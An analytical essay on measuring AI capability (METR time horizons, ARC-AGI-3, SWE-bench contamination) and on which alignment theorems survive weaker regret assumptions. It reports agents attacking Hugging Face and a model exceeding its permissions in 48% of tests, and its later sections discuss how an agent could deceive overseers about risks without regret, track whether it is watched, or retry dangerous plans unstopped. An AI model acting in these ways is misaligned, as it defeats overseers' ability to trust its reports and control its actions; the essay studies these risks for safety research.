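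METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The figures there imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. The gap depends partly on the curve. If β is the same for every model, which predicts results on unseen tasks better than the standard method, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. We can extend both versions to higher reliability:

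| Chance of success | Standard curve | Same β for every model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method. Still, a model with a headline horizon of 12 hours seems to succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour or less, and even that success rate is an average over tasks of the same length.

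Opus 4.6 also failed some very easy tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on every task under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. The curve does not show whether the model fails easy tasks occasionally, which a proportional bound of 0.1 would allow, or always fails a few of them, which would violate any bound below 1.

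METR describes the pattern for an older model, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average near 50% therefore included many tasks with a regret close to 1, assuming the tasks were possible. METR typically runs only six to eight attempts per task, so GPT-5 may be able to complete a few of the tasks it failed every time. A model with a 30% chance of success on a task would fail six attempts in a row about 12% of the time.

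The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes.

We also can't convert a time horizon into the goal depth of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. METR wants tasks that nobody could split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The theorem's goals are repetitive in this way. Pushing a sticky door fifty times and counting the openings has a depth of 101, but METR would count it as a very short task.

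By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's task suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Even if a model passed all 31 on the first attempt, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are much larger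 than one would expect from the models' coding results.

### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player uses as well as whether it finishes, so 60% doesn't mean a model solved 60% of the games.

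OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on games outside the public set. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model retains from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The scores also depend on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

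| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum effort. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have pointed out how much the higher score depends on the harness.

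The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference can't come from what training put into them. The necessity theorems apply to the whole agent, here the model together with its harness, so Astra with the Provider Adapter is in effect a different agent with a better memory. Nayebi and Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent must have some regret if it remembers two histories as the same when they call for different actions. A model that leaves a rule out of its notes may lose it under the Standard harness, which plausibly explains much of the gap.

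That agent's average score gives a uniform bound on its performance, but the bound is weak unless the average is very close to the maximum. Suppose the score is an average over 50 equally weighted games and 100% is the best possible result. At 62.7%, the model could fail 18 of the games completely and do almost perfectly on the rest. At 99.9%, it can fall at most 5 points short on any single game, which is a real worst-case guarantee for those 50. At 98.6%, only about one point lower, it could fall 70 points short on one game.

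These guarantees cover only the games tested, and each level has its own fixed goal, whereas the goal theorem requires success at many goals in one environment. The games are also deterministic. The theorem's error bound shrinks to zero when every transition probability is 0 or 1, so an agent that met the condition would reveal the transition function exactly. But success in such games does not show whether an agent can estimate a 30% chance. ARC Prize cautions that the games are not as complex or open-ended as the real world.

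Within these limits, Astra learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept shorthand notes on the positions of objects, the effects of controls and multi-step plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a simulator-like program for a maze game with guards, and another program that checked its predictions against what happened. The first program is a world model in the sense of an approximate transition function, but Astra built it while playing. So training may not need to cover an environment if it teaches a model to work out the rules of new ones, at least when the rules are deterministic and exploring carries little penalty.

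### SWE-bench Verified and problems in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each bug and the code from before it was fixed, and succeeds if its own fix passes tests it cannot see. Developers widely used the benchmark to compare coding models until OpenAI audited it in February 2026.

The audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that some of the problems had been in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it.

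Contamination also explained some suspicious successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

OpenAI also found faults in the tests themselves. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In one, the tests import a function by a name that never appears in the description, so they reject a correct fix that uses any other name. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which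 left little room for honest improvement.

The basic statistical bound needs test cases that played no part in training. Otherwise, a high score may show only that a model does well on cases it trained on, and such on-distribution success is no evidence of a regret bound on new bugs. Contamination can raise scores and flawed tests can lower them, so we can't infer from the total score how well a model fixes unfamiliar code.

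OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found less contamination in it. But in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the original benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

METR's results raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Of its 228 tasks, 34 are public. Without them, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop may only reflect how much a few tasks can influence the estimate, but outsiders had to ask Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks.

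### Limits of evidence from deployed models

Developers do not disclose the full make-up of their training data, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more common a kind of task is in a benchmark than in training. For example, we don't know whether Astra trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, so we can't tell whether its score is evidence of good coverage or of generalisation beyond the training distribution. Keeping the test games private rules out memorising them, but Astra could still have trained on similar games.

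A model may also fail because of poor execution rather than a missing world model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that on one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels when the harness retained its reasoning. Execution errors are more likely to cause failure on long tasks. A model that knows exactly what to do but makes an unrecoverable error on average once every 200 steps will finish a 200-step task only 37% of the time.

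Benchmarks also sample cases instead of searching for the worst one. A random sample of KataGo's games would almost never have included the amateur-level trick that beat it. Developers do write tests around known failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one based on an incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is a clear improvement on one known problem, but we can't infer that Astra would respect its limits everywhere, just as KataGo's defence against one ring attack did not protect it from the next.

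### Rapid gains on new tasks

A more optimistic reading of the same evidence is that broad training covers far more than its nominal tasks. Astra's gains did not depend entirely on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The games were not public, so memorising particular tasks is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The improvement also fits the evidence that language models trained on more environments do better on unseen ones.

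Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR also finds similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ greatly. The trends are also similar at 50% and 80% reliability.

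Suppose horizons keep doubling every four months, as they did in METR's earlier plot, and the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon. Tasks that a model now completes half the time would then reach 80% about 13 months later. Regret could become low on every task in a fixed list, even though newer models would still fail at longer tasks. Lu and colleagues' impossibility result does not rule this out, because it concerns goals of unlimited depth.

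The weakness in this reading is that most of the fast progress has been on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real research work. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The comparison is loose because the two horizons are measured on different tasks, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if training covered checkable tasks better than messy ones.

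## Alignment conclusions that survive the weaker theorems

Several arguments in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) rely on theorems that assume a uniform regret bound, which deployed models do not meet. Four common claims are that overseers could extract a world model from any capable agent, that capable agents must understand the causal effects of their actions, that different capable agents come to share an internal structure that researchers can learn to read, and that capable agents must pursue goals coherently. We can restate each claim for an agent that has only low average regret on cases like those in its training, and see how much of it still holds.

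### Extracting an agent's world model

Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. A common worry is that agents will become capable in domains that nobody can model. Richens and colleagues answer that the agent can supply the model, because the goal theorem guarantees that overseers can recover the transition function from a sufficiently capable agent's choices. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) to matter most.

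If we assume only low average regret, Nayebi's version of the theorem still implies that the agent has a model that is accurate on average, provided the goals are spread evenly over all transitions. Ordinary training goals are not spread evenly, so we can conclude only that the agent models the transitions that mattered often in training.

It is also hard to check whether an agent meets even this condition. Overseers want the model for domains they don't understand, where they can't calculate regret because they don't know the best achievable result. They can still bound regret by observing how often the agent succeeds. An agent that achieves a goal 95% of the time has a regret of at most 0.05, since no agent succeeds more than 100% of the time. But the informative goals are ones that even the best agent achieves only about half the time. When a door opens half the time, the best robot achieves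 the fifty-push goal closest to even odds only 56% of the time, which proves only that its regret is at most 0.44. The overseers could count how often the door opens when the robot pushes it, but then they would be measuring the door themselves and wouldn't need the robot's model.

There are also practical obstacles. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as partial and spread across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect or update. Questioning the agent avoids the need to find these parts, but it takes many questions. An environment with a million states, five actions and five possible results per action has 25 million transitions, and testing each at fifty thresholds would take 1.25 billion goals.

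Richens and colleagues add that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

### A disaster that happens once in a thousand times

Suppose that restarting a boiler floods the basement with probability P = 0.001, and that the robot can always pump the water out again. For an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 up to goal depth n = 101, the goal theorem bounds the error in the recovered probability by

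√( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.0047.

This is nearly five times the probability, so the recovered figure could be anything from 0 to 0.0057. For a plan with 500 restarts, the real chance of at least one flood is 39%, but the extracted model's estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

A tighter proof based on the same goals would not help much. Fifty restarts usually pass without a flood, so the best choice at every threshold is to bet on "at most k floods". A robot that believes floods are impossible makes exactly the same choices and has no regret at all. Even a perfect robot would make the same choices for any probability below about 1.4%. To tell a flood risk of 0.001 from zero, the goals would need at least 693 restarts:

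| True probability | Error bound at depth 101 (δ = 0.1) | Error bound as a multiple of the probability | Trials before a perfect agent's choices differ from those of an agent that believes the event is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.4 | 7 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.7 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 15 | 6,932 |

The full worst-case condition covers more than the counting goals, including choices between a flood at the next restart and some number of heads in a row from a fair coin. A robot that chose nine heads over a flood, but a flood over eleven heads, would reveal that the flood risk is roughly between 0.0005 and 0.002. But training would reward such choices only about once in a thousand attempts, and an average over many goals gives them almost no weight. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with some regret or a limited goal depth need not learn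 every low-probability transition.

A developer can make floods matter in training by penalising them heavily. A penalty of 1,000 per flood lowers the average reward by 1 per restart, which would be enough to affect training. But the developer has to think of floods in advance, and the training has to include some. The theorem doesn't cover disasters that nobody can undo.

Overseers should therefore read a zero in an extracted model as "too rare to detect with these goals", but they may not. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of automation bias, the documented tendency of operators to rely on a model's predictions even when those predictions are flawed or out of distribution.

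Such gaps can go unnoticed until a plan depends on them. Lu and colleagues, who certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, tested the effect of such gaps in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door almost optimally. But when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Their separate accuracy measurements covered only transitions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, so they don't show how well certification works for rare events.

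### Understanding the effects of actions

AI systems sometimes seem to offer competence without understanding. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. They argue that this cannot happen with a sufficiently robust controller, because people can always extract a causal model from it. Such models would make it easier to use the formal definitions of harm, deception and intent that some safety methods depend on.

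The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions. If we require only low average regret over the shifts that occur in training, we can expect to recover only the causal links that those shifts test, and perhaps only approximately.

Nayebi has a weaker result that requires no shifts. If an agent has low average regret on the counting goals, its choices approximately reveal how likely each result is when the agent deliberately takes each action. This is causal knowledge because it concerns what an action causes, not just what tends to accompany it.

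The effects of actions in a training environment can differ from their true effects when developers build the environment from recordings. Suppose operators open a relief valve only when they hear a pipe rattling. In the recordings, the pipe bursts after 20% of openings, but if operators opened the valve at random times, the pipe would burst after only 2%. An agent trained in a simulator based on these recordings will learn the 20% figure. Nayebi's error bound includes an extra term for this mismatch, so the recovered probability could be 18 percentage points from the true effect even if the agent had no regret.

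An agent that has learned by acting in the real environment should therefore know the usual effects of its usual actions. The safety methods need more than this, because it leaves out causal links between things the agent doesn't control, like the pump and the lamp on the same circuit. It also leaves out most counterfactuals, and whether an action harmed someone usually depends on what would have happened without it. Nayebi notes an exception for deterministic environments, where every action has one certain result, so the transition function also determines what a different action would have led to.

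### Shared internal structure

Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal activations represent, would be much more useful if different capable models represented things in the same way, since a tool developed for one model would then work on the next. Nayebi's convergence theorem supports the idea that they do, but only for agents that have vanishing regret on the same tests and store nothing the tests don't require.

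If regret is merely small, the conclusion can fail. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of models that includes language models and image classifiers. These models represent each input and each possible answer as a vector, and give an answer a higher probability the more closely its vector lines up with the input's. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, then an invertible linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be as close as we like on average without any linear transformation relating their representations.

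We can see why with four answers spaced evenly around a circle. One model puts them in the order cat, dog, car, truck, and another in the order cat, car, dog, truck. Each input's vector has length 1 and points the same way as the vector for its correct answer. If the answer vectors have length 10, both models give the correct answer a probability of over 99.99%, so their predictions are almost identical. But "cat" and "car" are opposites in the first model and at right angles in the second, so no linear transformation maps one model's answer vectors onto the other's. The predictions differ only in how they rank the wrong answers, which get almost no weight in an average over the data.

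Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers with similarly good performance can have substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on variation in log-probabilities, that guarantees similar representations when it is small. Wider networks were closer by this measure in their synthetic experiments, which gives some reason to expect more convergence in larger models.

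Usama (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from 8 families on 800 reasoning problems and concluded that their similar representations come from shared constraints on processing the input, not from shared ways of reasoning. Average convergence between models can also conceal variation from one context to another (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025).

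The assumption that agents store nothing extra is the most serious problem for safety. Two robots could do equally well on every test while one also keeps track of whether a camera is watching it. Overseers would want to find that information, but Nayebi's theorem covers only agents that don't store it. So researchers can reasonably expect an interpretability tool to transfer between models for common inputs, but they need to check it again on each new model, especially when looking for something that ordinary tests don't require.

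### Coherent pursuit of goals

The argument that capable agents must be coherent is older than the world-model theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins by asking why an AI would use expected utility to make decisions. The usual answer is that inconsistent preferences lead an agent to waste resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

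*There are no coherence theorems* rejects the first premise of an argument that we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility. That premise is that there are theorems showing that an agent we cannot represent this way is liable to pursue a dominated strategy (one that some available alternative beats). The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The essay objects that the well-known theorems assume more than the avoidance of dominated strategies. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the first premise more precise and argues that it is false in general.

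One disputed assumption is that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose a robot prefers fresh coffee to stale coffee but has no preference between tea and either of them. It might swap fresh coffee for tea and then tea for stale coffee, ending up worse off than it began. It can avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. But we still can't assign each drink a number that reproduces the robot's preferences, because tea would need the same number as both fresh and stale coffee.

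The conclusion can also be uninformative. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that rewards exactly those twitches.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches the weaker conclusion that advanced AI need not be coherent, but will face some pressure towards coherence if it is already somewhat goal-directed.

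The strength of that pressure depends on what training tests. If a taxi ride costs $20, a full loop through the three cities wastes $60. If training offers the whole loop in one episode in 10,000, the inconsistent preferences cost an average of 0.6 cents per episode, which creates little pressure to remove them. We should therefore expect an agent's choices to be consistent where training often exposes inconsistency and penalizes it, but we can't conclude that the agent pursues one goal in every situation.

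### What an agent knows and what it wants

Even a complete world model would not tell us an agent's goals. Richens and colleagues describe three problems, each of which involves finding an environment, a goal or a policy from the other two. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the policy and the environment. Their own method finds the environment from the policy and the goal, so the overseer has to supply the goal.

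The causal-model theorem also takes the objective as given, and the same causal model works for any objective that depends on its variables. A robot trying to keep the basement dry and a robot trying to flood it both need to know how the boiler works, and overseers could extract the same model from each. Evidence that an agent has a good world model therefore helps show what it can do, but not what it will try to do.

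Learning an agent's goal requires variety in its environments. According to Richens and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine the reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments, just as their own method needs behaviour under several goals. In CoinRun, researchers had to move the coin to tell that agents were going to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

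The extraction method also assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals it receives. Suppose a robot wants its overseers to believe that the boiler is safe, so it always bets on "at most k floods". With fifty restarts and a flood risk of 0.001, an honest robot makes the same bets. The dishonest robot has no regret, and the overseers recover a flood risk of zero from both. If floods happened 30% of the time, the dishonest robot would lose most of its bets at low thresholds, and the overseers would notice. The robot can therefore deceive its overseers without regret in the cases where they most need its knowledge.

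### Retraining on deployment data

Defenders of the stronger arguments can reply that the training distribution keeps growing, because developers collect failures from deployed systems and retrain on them. A case that is rare today will eventually be common enough to learn. Lu and colleagues recommend a more targeted version, which concentrates training on the transitions that many long plans must pass through.

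Learning from deployment data works well for failures that are frequent, visible and recoverable. If 1,000 robots each restart ten boilers a day and one restart in 1,000 causes a flood, there will be about ten floods a day, and the developer will soon have plenty of data. But a failure that happens once in ten million restarts will take about 1,000 days to appear, and if it can't be undone, the developer will have no example to learn from until the disaster has happened. The fleet also provides no evidence about the effects of actions it never takes.

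Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only agents that adapt to a new environment without retraining, since an agent that can retrain there doesn't need to have known the environment's causal structure beforehand. So the more a developer relies on retraining, the less we can infer from a model's competence about what it knew when it was deployed.

### Competition between developers

Competition won't necessarily remove systems that fail outside their training distribution, because, like training, it selects for average results. Suppose a careless robot causes a flood once in 1,000 restarts, each flood costs its owner $500, and a reliable robot costs $1 more per restart. The careless robot's floods cost the owner an average of 50 cents per restart, so a well-informed owner will choose it. If each flood also does $5,000 of damage to the neighbours, the total cost is $5.50 per restart, but the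 owner will still choose the careless robot unless they are liable for that damage. Buyers may also not know the risk, since someone who watches 200 restarts has an 82% chance of seeing no floods.

Competition comes closer to a worst-case condition when opponents profit from finding weaknesses. If a trader could make money by leading an AI system through a loop like the one with the taxis, someone would probably look for such loops, and developers would have to remove them. This is the strongest case for expecting coherence, but it applies only to weaknesses that an opponent can find and exploit for profit. Finding KataGo's weakness took an adversary trained for the purpose.

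### Whether limited knowledge limits danger

According to the last reply, it is reassuring that agents know little outside their training distribution. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to generalise is limited by how well it can learn the way the world works, so we have no guarantee of long-horizon success in domains that are infeasible to model. Suppose an agent's plan has 50 steps, and it expects each to succeed 99% of the time, but in unfamiliar conditions each succeeds only 95% of the time. The agent expects the plan to work 61% of the time, but it works only 8% of the time.

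That does limit dangerous plans that must work the first time. But if the agent can try 30 times without anyone stopping it, it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The theorems concern how reliably an agent succeeds, whereas an overseer needs every attempt to fail.

Many dangerous abilities also lie well inside the training distribution. Programs can check answers to software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, so developers can train models on them extensively. An agent may also learn about an unfamiliar environment while operating in it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a simulator for a game it was playing.

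The theorems don't support the reassuring conclusion either. They show that an agent that performs well enough must know certain things, but an agent that performs worse may know them too. An agent can also cause harm because of what it doesn't know, as when a robot keeps restarting a boiler because it has never learned that the boiler can flood the basement.
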